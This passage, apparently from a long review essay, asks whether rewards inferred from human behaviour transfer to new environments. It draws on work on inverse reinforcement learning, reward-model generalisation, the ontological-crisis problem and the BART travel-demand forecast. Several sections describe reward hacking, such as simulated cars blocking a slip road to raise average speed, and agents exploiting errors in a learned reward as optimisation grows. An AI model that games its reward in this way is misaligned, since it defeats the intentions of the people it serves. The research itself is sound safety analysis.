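Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The explanation that the demonstrator wants nothing and the explanation that she wants exactly her own actions each consist of her policy plus a few extra symbols, so both are close to the minimum. The explanation that she wants a long trip differs from the sensible one only by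 two added minus signs, so their complexity is nearly the same. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, but this is less certain, and they state it as a conjecture. A full account of human bias would be very detailed. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and one person's judgement sometimes changes after a conversation. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its exact opposite.

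Watching the person in more environments doesn't solve this problem either. A learner can determine a reward from two experts in different environments when it knows how they choose. If it doesn't know, it can also explain whatever people do in the second environment by changing its assumptions about how they choose, without changing the reward it attributes to them.

Shah and colleagues credit Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, with the same impossibility argument. He considered an even easier version of the task, in which an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer could predict and imitate her perfectly. But to do better than she does, by her own standards, a system must know which of her actions are mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them. Modelling her behaviour more accurately only brings the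 system closer to repeating her errors.

Christiano doubts that a model of human error would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. People are not rational agents with some noise added, and the most principled account of what the brain optimises may be reproductive success, which is not what researchers want to learn. He thinks simple error models work well enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably won't work for designing a city or running a company. The tasks with mazes and robot bodies are clearly narrow too.

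### Assumptions, other evidence and learned biases

People do infer each other's preferences, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are likely, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone. They hope that a few modest assumptions, plus enough data, will be sufficient. For example, assuming that people usually do reasonably well at simple tasks would rule out the explanation that a commuter wants long trips but fails every morning to take one.

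A learner can also use evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, also called Alice, who calls a bet from Bob. She might want to win his money, or to lose to him because she hopes to seduce him. If Alice is a program, someone can read her code to find out which. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half. The other judges Bob's hand by his confident manner and calls when her chance is *below* a half. Both make the same move, but someone reading the code can infer their opposite aims, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. Nobody has reliable names for the variables in a human brain.

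It would be much easier to ask the commuter whether she knows about the back road. The learner would then need to assume that she understands the question and answers honestly. This is also a model of her behaviour, but a more plausible one than assuming she knows the roads perfectly.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could infer biases from data with some help. They simulated twelve demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried positive or negative rewards. One demonstrator planned rationally, two discounted hyperbolically, one was short-sighted, and two were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were noisy versions of these. The learner represented the planner as a neural network whose structure imitates step-by-step planning.

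One method first trained this network on 7,000 demonstrations for which the learner knew the reward, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. A second method, which had no known rewards, started with a network that imitated a rational planner, then adjusted that network and the inferred rewards together to fit the demonstrations. Other learners kept a fixed assumption about how the demonstrator plans. The table gives the true reward earned by planning optimally on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

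| What the learner did | All twelve demonstrators | Rational, no noise | Rational, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Learned planner and rewards together, from a rational start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Assumed optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Assumed near-optimality, with an exact planner | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |
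| Learned planner and rewards together, without the rational start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Learning the biases did better on average than either fixed assumption. Yet the exact planner, which ignored bias, scored between 87.5 and 98.9 for the five biased demonstrators without noise, and beat both successful learning methods for all five. Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural planner's errors outweighed the benefit of learning biases. The exact planner failed badly for some of the noisy demonstrators, so in this test unmodelled noise did more harm than unmodelled bias. That may be because a biased demonstrator who still ends up on the best square reveals where it is, whatever the route, but human lives seldom have such a clear destination.

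The method without the rational start illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The rewards it inferred were almost worthless. But when Shah and colleagues moved the walls and tested each method's predictions of the demonstrator's next action, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the rational demonstrator's actions, while no other method exceeded 63.6%. A learner that predicts people's behavior well in new surroundings may therefore still be wrong about their values.

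These results come from simulated demonstrators with the same bias in every task. Shah and colleagues consider that a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

### How much error a learner can tolerate

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. So it matters a great deal whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right reward.

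Skalse and Abate's first results, from 2022, favour the noisily rational model over the optimal one, which tolerates no misspecification. A learner that assumes noisy rationality will infer a reward with the correct best policies from any demonstrator who takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often. The commuter doesn't meet this condition, because her most frequent choice isn't the best one. The guarantee also covers only the environment in which the demonstrations took place. If the learner must also rank *all* policies correctly there, the noisily rational model tolerates only a wrong temperature.

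Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then asked how large the errors could be. They compare two rewards by removing everything that makes no difference in a given environment, such as shaping, and scaling what remains to the same size. Half the distance between the results is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They prove three results about the worst case:

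- If a demonstrator's policy differs from the noisily rational model by any amount, however small, the error can come arbitrarily close to 1.
- If the learner assumes a slightly wrong discount factor, the error can reach about 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards.
- If the learner is slightly wrong about the dynamics that the demonstrator plans with, the error can again reach about 0.5.

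The commuter's ignorance is an error about dynamics, since she plans as if the back road did not exist.

The first result can arise when a person is almost indifferent. Suppose she values tea 0.001 above coffee, and the temperature is 1. She will then choose tea 50.025% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference will choose it 49.975% of the time. A tiny bias towards coffee could make her behave exactly like the second person, and the learner would infer the opposite reward. The error would be 1 because the measure doesn't depend on how strong her preference is. But she would lose almost nothing if the learner served her coffee, so a large error on this scale doesn't always mean a large loss.

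*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion, though it also begins with a negative theorem. When actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations there is a demonstrator who differs from the assumed model as little as you like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest possible squared distance between rewards. The proof constructs this demonstrator by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, and it is hard to imagine a human bias that would do it.

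Their positive theorem bounds the average error. Let θ* be the parameters of the true reward and θ̃ the parameters that the learner infers. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the average mismatch between the assumed and real probabilities of the person's actions, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Halving the mismatch halves the bound. The constant c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*, which roughly requires the evidence to point ever more clearly towards one set of parameters. Hong and colleagues give an intuitive version: if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate should never make her switch to vanilla. They also found a simple navigation problem that breaks the assumption.

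They bound D for particular biases as well. If a person's beliefs about where her actions lead are wrong by at most Δ, then D is at most

2|A|Rₘₐₓ Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions and Rₘₐₓ the largest reward. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 800Δ. Even a Δ of 0.01 allows a D of 8, which is too large to guarantee much. The practical case for optimism therefore depends on the experiments.

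In the first experiments, simulated demonstrators moved through a grid with lava, a waypoint worth 1 and a goal worth more. The learner had to infer the goal's value. Some demonstrators underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction, and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward grew with the mismatch between the demonstrator's behaviour and the behaviour the learner assumed, but small mismatches did not cause large errors.

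Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how the player flew. The researchers collected games from ten people and trained one policy to copy their combined play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. A learner that assumed skilful play could therefore infer the wrong position. As the researchers gradually changed the learner's assumed model of the player from a near-optimal one to the policy trained on human play, the error in the inferred position fell.

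This is rare evidence from real human mistakes, but the conditions were favorable. The learner had to infer only one number, and the researchers knew the correct answer, which no one studying human values does. They also had a policy trained on the players' own games to use as the accurate model.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The theorems are compatible because they address different questions. Skalse and Abate allow any reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state, and they consider the worst case. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, and they average over the data that a demonstrator would produce. They treat the ambiguity that remains even with a perfect demonstrator as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that the data seldom single out one reward in practice, and that Hong and colleagues largely leave open the question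 of when strong log-concavity holds.

They also disagree about how to measure error. The squared distance between a tiny reward and its negative is tiny, although the two rank behaviors in opposite order. Doubling a reward can produce a large squared distance without changing any decision. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist. Skalse and Abate's measure avoids both problems but, as the tea drinker example shows, it can assign a very large error to a harmless mistake.

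The most important difference for portable values is how much the learner knows in advance. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might remove some of their worst cases. For example, if only a single transition earns reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm, because it does not affect which policy is best. The restriction in Lunar Lander was similarly strong, since the learner already knew everything about the reward except the pad's position. Someone who knew nearly everything about human values could probably learn the rest from imperfect people. It is much less clear that the favourable results apply to a learner that starts with little such knowledge.

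Even Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't extend to new environments. They measure error in the reward itself because some environments' dynamics amplify small differences between the learned and true rewards. They therefore could not bound how badly a policy trained on the learned reward would perform in an unknown environment. Villin and colleagues' guarantee does cover new environments, but it allows for only a slightly suboptimal expert, and the commuter loses five minutes on a trip that could take 25.

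### When mistakes are informative

A person's mistakes can also help a learner that understands them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver in traffic. A driver who plans well ahead behaves the same way whether she prefers high or low speeds, so her driving doesn't reveal her preference. A short-sighted driver reveals hers, because she makes the mistake of starting to overtake on the right if she likes speed but stays in lane if she prefers to go slowly.

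Chan and colleagues simulated demonstrators with eight kinds of irrationality on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner knew exactly how each demonstrator was irrational and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For seven of the eight kinds, some degree of irrationality let the learner infer the reward more accurately than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. Demonstrators who overestimated the chance of good outcomes were the most informative, followed by those who treated nearly all possible outcomes of an action as equally likely.

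But when the learner wrongly assumed that a systematically biased demonstrator was noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial beliefs. The same mistakes can therefore be unusually good evidence or misleading, depending on how the learner models the demonstrator's behaviour.

Chan and colleagues also found that a learner that knew the type of bias, but not its exact strength, did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This makes the third premise more plausible than the worst-case theorems alone would suggest. For example, an observer who knows that commuters often overlook roads has good reason to doubt that this commuter loves the highway and to expect that she might try the tunnel, even without knowing which roads she has overlooked.

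## The size and kind of change tested

The argument's fourth premise is that future changes will resemble those in the experiments. When the dynamics change, the mathematical guarantee for small changes weakens as the change grows. The guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of change, and for those, size is a poor guide to whether an inferred reward will survive.

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w, and the learner has inferred the weights ŵ. If φ lists how much of each feature a trip contains, the error in the learner's score for that trip is

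(ŵ − w) · φ.

A feature adds to the error only if its weight is wrong and the trip contains some of it. If the commuter moves to a huge city where every trip takes 90 minutes, nearly everything about her driving changes, but a learner with the right weight on minutes still scores her routes correctly. A learner that gives pedestrians no weight will badly misjudge a new short cut through the shopping precinct, even if the only change is that her old city has removed the bollards.

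*Rewarding DINO* (2026) reports experiments on a robot reward model, which uses images and a written goal to predict how much reward each moment of behaviour deserves. When the goal was reworded, the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly fell by only 0.002. When the model had learned from a robot opening a drawer and then had to judge one closing it, the share fell from 0.93 to 0.51, about what guessing would achieve, even though the two tasks are physically very similar. Much of the loss came from random flailing, which the model still gave some reward although its true reward is almost zero. The model's rankings of skilled behaviour worsened less, with the rank correlation falling from 0.94 to 0.72.

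It is more useful to sort changes by what they affect. A change can alter the agent's body or the layout of its world, vary a feature that was previously constant, move to a new topic, strengthen the optimiser, or create situations where the concepts used to define the reward no longer apply.

### New layouts and bodies

In the maze and ant tests, the reward still depended on features that the demonstrations had covered, which were the goal's position in the maze and forward speed for the ant. The same was true of most of the successful transfers described so far, including those with new winds on a grid and new walls in small mazes. The main exception is GIFT, which used a language model to help extend a reward to unfamiliar objects.

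Many real changes are also like this, such as roadworks, a new bus timetable or a sprained wrist. The fourth premise is reasonable for these changes, though the ant's large shortfall shows that familiar features don't guarantee good performance.

### Features missing from the training data

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied what a robot should do when it meets something its designer never considered. In their example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target quickly and should prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on terrain with only dirt, grass and targets, but the robot then encounters lava. Her reward contains no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive into the lava.

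Their solution is to treat the reward Alice wrote as *evidence* about what she wants, and not as a definition of it. They assume that she probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If w̃ stands for the weights she wrote and w for the weights that express what she really wants, the probability that she writes w̃ is proportional to

exp(β w · φ̃).

Here φ̃ lists the average amount of each feature that a robot following w̃ would encounter in the training environment, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the possible values of w from w̃.

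There is no lava in the training environment, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward Alice writes, and the lava weight drops out of the calculation. If the robot's initial beliefs about lava are independent of its beliefs about other terrain, seeing her reward doesn't change what it believes about lava. It does learn that Alice dislikes grass, because grass affected the behaviour she was choosing between. A robot that read the reward literally would instead take the missing penalty to mean that lava is harmless.

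This uncertainty helps only if the robot takes it into account when planning. As with Lazzati and Metelli's method, maximising the average over all the remaining possibilities would mean acting on a single average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of possible weights and choose the path ξ whose worst score is highest:

maximise over ξ the minimum over w of w · φ(ξ).

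Since some of the sampled weights penalise lava heavily, the robot goes around it.

The experiments used simulated grids. The training terrain was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test terrain. In one version, two sensors always agreed during training, but in testing one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target. A robot that followed the written reward literally could mistake lava cells for its destination, while the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. In a harder version, no feature directly identified lava, and the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each cell. The cautious robot still avoided lava much as it had in the simple versions.

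The robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target and the reward used only those labels. The classifier had no label for lava, so it sometimes labelled a lava cell as a target. The labelling removed most of the evidence that the cell was unusual. A system that describes new situations in old categories may therefore be unable to recognise that they are new.

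The method applies to demonstrations as well as written rewards. In one of its approximations, the robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's reward, treats that behaviour as a set of demonstrations, and runs ordinary IRL on it. A learner watching the commuter could reason the same way if it knew that bollards had always kept her out of the precinct. It would treat her concern for pedestrians as unknown and stay out when the bollards disappeared.

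This kind of caution can reveal some of the places where a reward isn't portable, though it doesn't make the reward portable. But it also makes the robot avoid good surprises along with bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold and suggest that the robot ask its designer about such cases. They also assume that the true reward is roughly a weighted sum of the available features. If the robot described terrain by its colour values, there might be no weighted sum that matched what Alice wanted.

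Outside a small grid, almost every situation is new in some respect, so it is harder for a system to know what to ask about. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, describes a system that learns from examples of happy people. Nearly everything in those examples that looks human and happy is about two metres tall and has moral worth, so the examples can't show which of these properties matters. A system that counts happy-looking figures could score highest by making vast numbers of tiny mechanical ones. Soares would like the system to notice the ambiguity and ask. But it might spend weeks asking about wind patterns and differences in elevation, and ask whether brains are necessary only after its operators had lost interest. Nothing in the training data shows the system which of these questions to ask first, though people find it obvious.

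### New topics and new wording

Language models allow a comparison that resembles the one between inferred rewards and copied policies. Engineers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred answer. They can use these to train an *explicit reward model*, which converts a language model's internal representation of an answer into a score. Alternatively, they can use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model itself to make preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. DPO needs no separate reward model, but the policy it produces implies a reward of its own:

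r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, π₀ is the model before this training, and β is a constant. Researchers can therefore test both kinds of reward in the same way, by measuring how often the preferred answer gets the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time.

Early results favoured explicit rewards. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same data and tested them on chat, instruction-following and summarisation. On data from the same source as the training set, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons, practically a tie. On data from other sources, it was more accurate in more than 90% of comparisons, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average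 and 7% at most.

Lin and colleagues then used each reward to label fresh answers for further DPO training. They measured how often the resulting model's answers beat GPT-4's, adjusting for length. The rate was 10.09% before the extra training. After two rounds, it was 13.86% with labels from the explicit reward and 11.13% with labels from the implicit one. As with the maze and the ant, a separate reward seemed more robust than one implicit in a policy.

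Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that which kind of reward does better depends on whether the wording or the subject changes. They trained both kinds on six language models and tested new wording separately from new subjects. The table shows the average share of pairs that each kind ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
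|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| General chat | Answers paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Maths | Same source | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Maths | Maths from another source | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The explicit reward did better when the wording changed, but the implicit reward was ahead by ten percentage points after a move from chat to maths and code. Both were close to guessing after a move from maths to chat and code, so a near-perfect score on maths problems did not predict how well either reward would judge a conversation.

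Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness with wording to how each reward learns. Training an explicit reward on one answer also changes the scores of answers with similar internal representations, and answers with similar meanings usually have similar representations. Training an implicit reward depends much more on the exact words. In a simple test, they trained both kinds on a few ways of agreeing and disagreeing with a statement, then rephrased the answers. The explicit reward ranked every rephrased pair correctly, while the implicit one ranked only about 2% correctly, far below chance. This happened because making one phrase for "I agree" more likely had made others with the same meaning less likely.

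They also tested the idea that implicit rewards do badly because a policy must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. The task was to find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward picked out correct routes 99.3% of the time, although its underlying model could not produce any. So a policy can encode accurate judgements about answers even when it can't produce good answers itself.

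More recent work still finds large differences between reward models. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, a DPO model's implicit reward scored 55.38 on average, while four explicit models of similar size scored between 61.91 and 69.97. Because these models were trained differently, the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the type of reward. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) points out that earlier evidence usually covered one training method at a time.

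The amount of text that changes, like physical size, is a poor guide to how well a reward will transfer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an explicit reward model that was right 72.3% of the time on familiar data. Translating the prompts into other languages, which changes nearly every word, reduced this to 70.29%. Replacing some of the words in the answers with random ones reduced it to 65.69%.

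These results weaken the case for treating the comparative conclusion as a general rule. They concern rewards learned from preferences and measure rankings rather than a new agent's behaviour. Still, they cover far more varied material than the control tasks, and in one important case the reward implied by a policy transferred better than the separate reward.

### A stronger optimiser

An inferred reward can also fail when nothing in the environment changes, because an agent that searches through more plans is more likely to find the reward's errors. Suppose an inferred reward is right about all but one in 10,000 possible plans, but scores those exceptions, which are terrible, above every other plan. An agent that considers ten random plans and takes the one with the highest score will choose a terrible plan about once in 1,000 attempts. An agent that considers 10,000 plans will do so 63%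 of the time, and one that considers 100,000 will do so almost always.

Real errors are rarely so extreme, but the pattern is familiar. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published what is now the standard result, that as a language model optimises a learned reward harder, its true performance first rises and then stalls or declines. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) describe this result and then ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support.

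In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The learner has M comparisons, and K measures how far the new policy may depart from the original one, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. A fraction p of all answers is relevant to any particular prompt. The average gain in true reward can then be no larger than

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

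The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. When K is small, more optimisation can help. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the limit comes from the data, and further optimisation mostly risks exploiting errors in the learned reward.

If pM is 1,000, the data allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations. Because logarithms grow very slowly, doubling that ceiling would require pM to reach about eight trillion. More preference data therefore makes a reward safe to optimise somewhat harder, but preparing for a much stronger optimiser this way would take a very large amount of data.

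An experiment supported this formula. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and its scores counted as the true reward. Much smaller models learned rewards from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each prompt, Aouad and colleagues selected the answer with the highest learned reward from up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest model, the best true reward achieved followed the predicted curve closely, with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.571 for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than its slow growth.

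Avoiding an explicit reward model doesn't solve the problem. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), policies trained with DPO deteriorate similarly when they move too far from the original model, and selecting the best of many answers has the same weakness.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) provides a test in more realistic control tasks. The method starts with a human-written reward that leads to bad behaviour when an agent optimises it. For example, rewarding average speed on a motorway led self-driving cars to block the slip road so that nobody else could join. The method compares the agent's behaviour with a reference policy's, uses preferences between the two to correct the reward, retrains the agent and repeats. Simulated judges with access to the true reward supplied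 the preferences.

One task was to give insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The original reward put the cost of treatment first, while the true reward put the patient's health first. Policies trained from scratch on the repaired rewards performed almost as well as possible on this task, the traffic task, and a pandemic lockdown task. The repaired rewards thus avoided the retraining failures that McKinney and colleagues had found.

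Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then kept training the new policies for much longer than the policies used during the repair. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the glucose task it eventually deteriorated, although the patient, the simulator and the reward were all unchanged. They ran only three random seeds per task, so it is hard to know how often this would happen. They advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is a sensible precaution, but it means there is a limit to how hard anyone should optimise the reward.

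In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend this concern to very capable agents. They consider a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes, and they call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold. This threshold lies between what a policy that knows nothing can achieve and what an agent achieves by competently optimising a reward unrelated to the true one. Under their conditions, acting at random is safe. A coding agent that acted randomly on an electricity grid's software would struggle to get a single change accepted, so it could hardly cause a blackout, whereas a highly capable agent with a slightly wrong reward could.

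They prove that, under these conditions, avoiding catastrophe would require the designer to supply an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results. Both findings depend heavily on the model's assumptions that nearly all outcomes are worth far less than the present state of affairs, and that an agent optimising an arbitrary reward would usually bring about one of them. These assumptions are plausible for an extremely powerful agent, but the theorem can't establish them. The result matters here because the state-only rewards that transferred best in the maze and ant tests depend only on outcomes in this sense. The new policies in those tests were trained for a limited time, so the tests give little evidence about what a far stronger optimiser would do with the same rewards.

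### New concepts

A reward can also stop making sense because its terms no longer fit the best available description of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. An ontology is the set of things and states that an agent uses to describe its environment. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, its goal no longer has a clear meaning, even though the room hasn't changed.

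In Soares's example of a learned goal, programmers want a system to make diamond, so they label training examples by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system later develops a better theory whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. If it can't find any "carbon atoms" in this theory, every outcome the theory allows looks equally worthless to it. Its decisions will then depend on the tiny chance that the new theory is false and that indivisible carbon atoms exist somewhere. People would identify carbon with nuclei that contain six protons, but the system needs some method for doing the same.

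De Blanc proposed one such method and tried it on a toy problem. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The method searches for a translation between the two descriptions that makes their predictions about the effects of moving and what the agent will observe agree as closely as possible. The method can then score each of the five cells by translating it back into the old four-cell description.

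The best translation from ten runs matched left end to left end and right end to right end. It matched the new middle cell to each of the old middle cells with a probability of about one half. The agent's goal was unchanged, with a score of 1 for the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else.

This goal was easy to translate because the agent could recognise the end of the corridor by sight. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would give the new second cell a score of 1 and the new middle cell a score of 0.503. It is unclear whether these scores are right, because the original goal doesn't specify how much the middle cell is worth, and more accurate predictions wouldn't settle it. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and invites readers to find something better.

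Both papers predate modern language models, which were trained on a great deal of physics and can easily connect carbon atoms with six-proton nuclei. That probably removes the difficulty where people have already agreed on a translation, but it helps less where they haven't. In Shah's example of voters who can copy themselves, somebody would have to decide what counts as one person, and past elections contain no example to learn from.

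### Several changes at once

The table lists the strongest evidence for each kind of change.

| What changes | Strongest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Layout or body, with familiar features | The moved wall and the damaged ant | Almost full transfer in the maze, but less than half the achievable score on the original ant |
| A feature that never varied in training | Lava grids of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Following the written reward literally could lead into lava; treating it as evidence avoided lava reliably only in the simpler versions |
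| Topic or wording | Paired reward models of Razin and colleagues | Explicit rewards did better with new wording, implicit ones after a move from chat to maths and code |
| Strength of the optimiser | Longer training by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Rewards held up for traffic and pandemic control but eventually failed for glucose |
| Concepts that describe the world | Corridor example of de Blanc | A translation preserved one simple goal in a five-cell world |

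Most of these studies changed one thing at a time, but real changes often arrive together. Suppose driverless taxis come to the commuter's city. They alter her travel times, a kind of change that inferred rewards have handled best. They also let her sleep or work on the way, and her past driving gives no evidence of how much she would value that. A company's route planner, which can compare far more options than she could, now optimises whatever reward it has inferred for her. If the car hits someone while she is asleep in the back, the city also has to decide whether she counts as the driver.

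## Predictions of human choices in changed surroundings

Transport planners and economists have worked on a smaller version of this problem for half a century. They use people's current choices to estimate what those people want, then forecast what they will do after a new railway, a new subsidy or 20 years of growth. Some researchers have later compared the forecasts with what happened. Of the studies with human demonstrators, these comparisons are the closest equivalent to the maze experiments. But nobody knows a real traveller's true reward, so researchers can only test predicted choices against actual ones.

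### A forecast for a new railway

In the early 1970s, the San Francisco Bay Area was building an electric railway called Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). The economist Daniel McFadden wanted to know whether a model of individual preferences could forecast demand for a form of transport that nobody there had used. As McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, his team surveyed travellers in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was running.

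The model gives the probability that a person chooses option i as

exp(β · zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β · zⱼ),

where zᵢ lists features of the option, such as its cost and travel time, and β contains their weights. This is the noisily rational model from IRL, applied to a single decision. It can make predictions about an unfamiliar railway because a rail trip, like a bus trip, has a price and takes a certain number of minutes.

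Kenneth Train, a colleague of McFadden's at Berkeley, published one set of weights in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977). The weights came from 771 workers whose choices he had recorded before BART service was available. Ten extra minutes of walking per round trip roughly halved the odds that a worker would take the bus. The workers behaved as if a minute of walking cost them 243% of their wage for that minute, compared with 91% for a minute on the bus.

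McFadden reports these shares of journeys to work:

| Mode | Predicted | Actual, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Car, alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |

The official forecast for BART had been about 15%. According to McFadden, it was loosely based on a gravity model and "a dollop of BART boosterism". A gravity model predicts traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them.

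McFadden also admits that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, so they underestimated how much BART would depend on passengers who arrived by car or bus. Train's test shows the size of this error because it separates BART passengers by how they reached the station.

| Mode | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Car, alone | 53.19% | 59.53% |
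| Carpool | 20.95% | 21.57% |
| Bus, reached on foot | 11.37% | 10.71% |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.20% | 1.42% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.53% | 0.63% |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.82% | 0.94% |
| BART, reached by car | 3.94% | 5.20% |

In this comparison, the model predicted a total BART share of 12.3%, but the actual share was 6.8%. Train then repeated the comparison without the option of walking to BART, and removed the four people who had chosen it. The predicted BART share fell to 6.3% and the actual share to 6.2%. Every figure in McFadden's table matches this second comparison once the bus rows and the BART rows are each added up and rounded. McFadden's famous forecast therefore appears to leave out walking to BART, the one option that the model predicted badly.

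The sample was also small. If four people made up 0.63% of the sample, it contained about 630 workers, and about 39 of them took BART in the second comparison. Chance could easily have moved that share by a percentage point, so the agreement to within a tenth of a point was partly luck.

Train looked for the cause of the errors. The model assumes that a new option does not change the ratio between the probabilities of any two existing options. This can inflate the predicted total for public transport, because a railway should take more passengers from buses than from cars. But two models without this assumption still overpredicted public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original model. Faulty data explained more of the error for buses. The walking times to bus stops came from a plan for 1980 that included bus lines nobody had built, so the stops seemed closer than they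 were.

Neither explanation accounts for most of the error about walking to BART. To make a forecast, Train had to assume that walking to BART and walking to a bus were alike in everything he had not measured. When he refitted the model to choices made after BART opened, he found that people avoided walking to BART significantly more than its times and costs could explain. He found no significant difference between BART and buses in how people valued a minute of walking, waiting or riding. The measured preferences therefore carried over fairly well, but the model lacked something specific to the new option, much as Alice's training terrain lacked lava.

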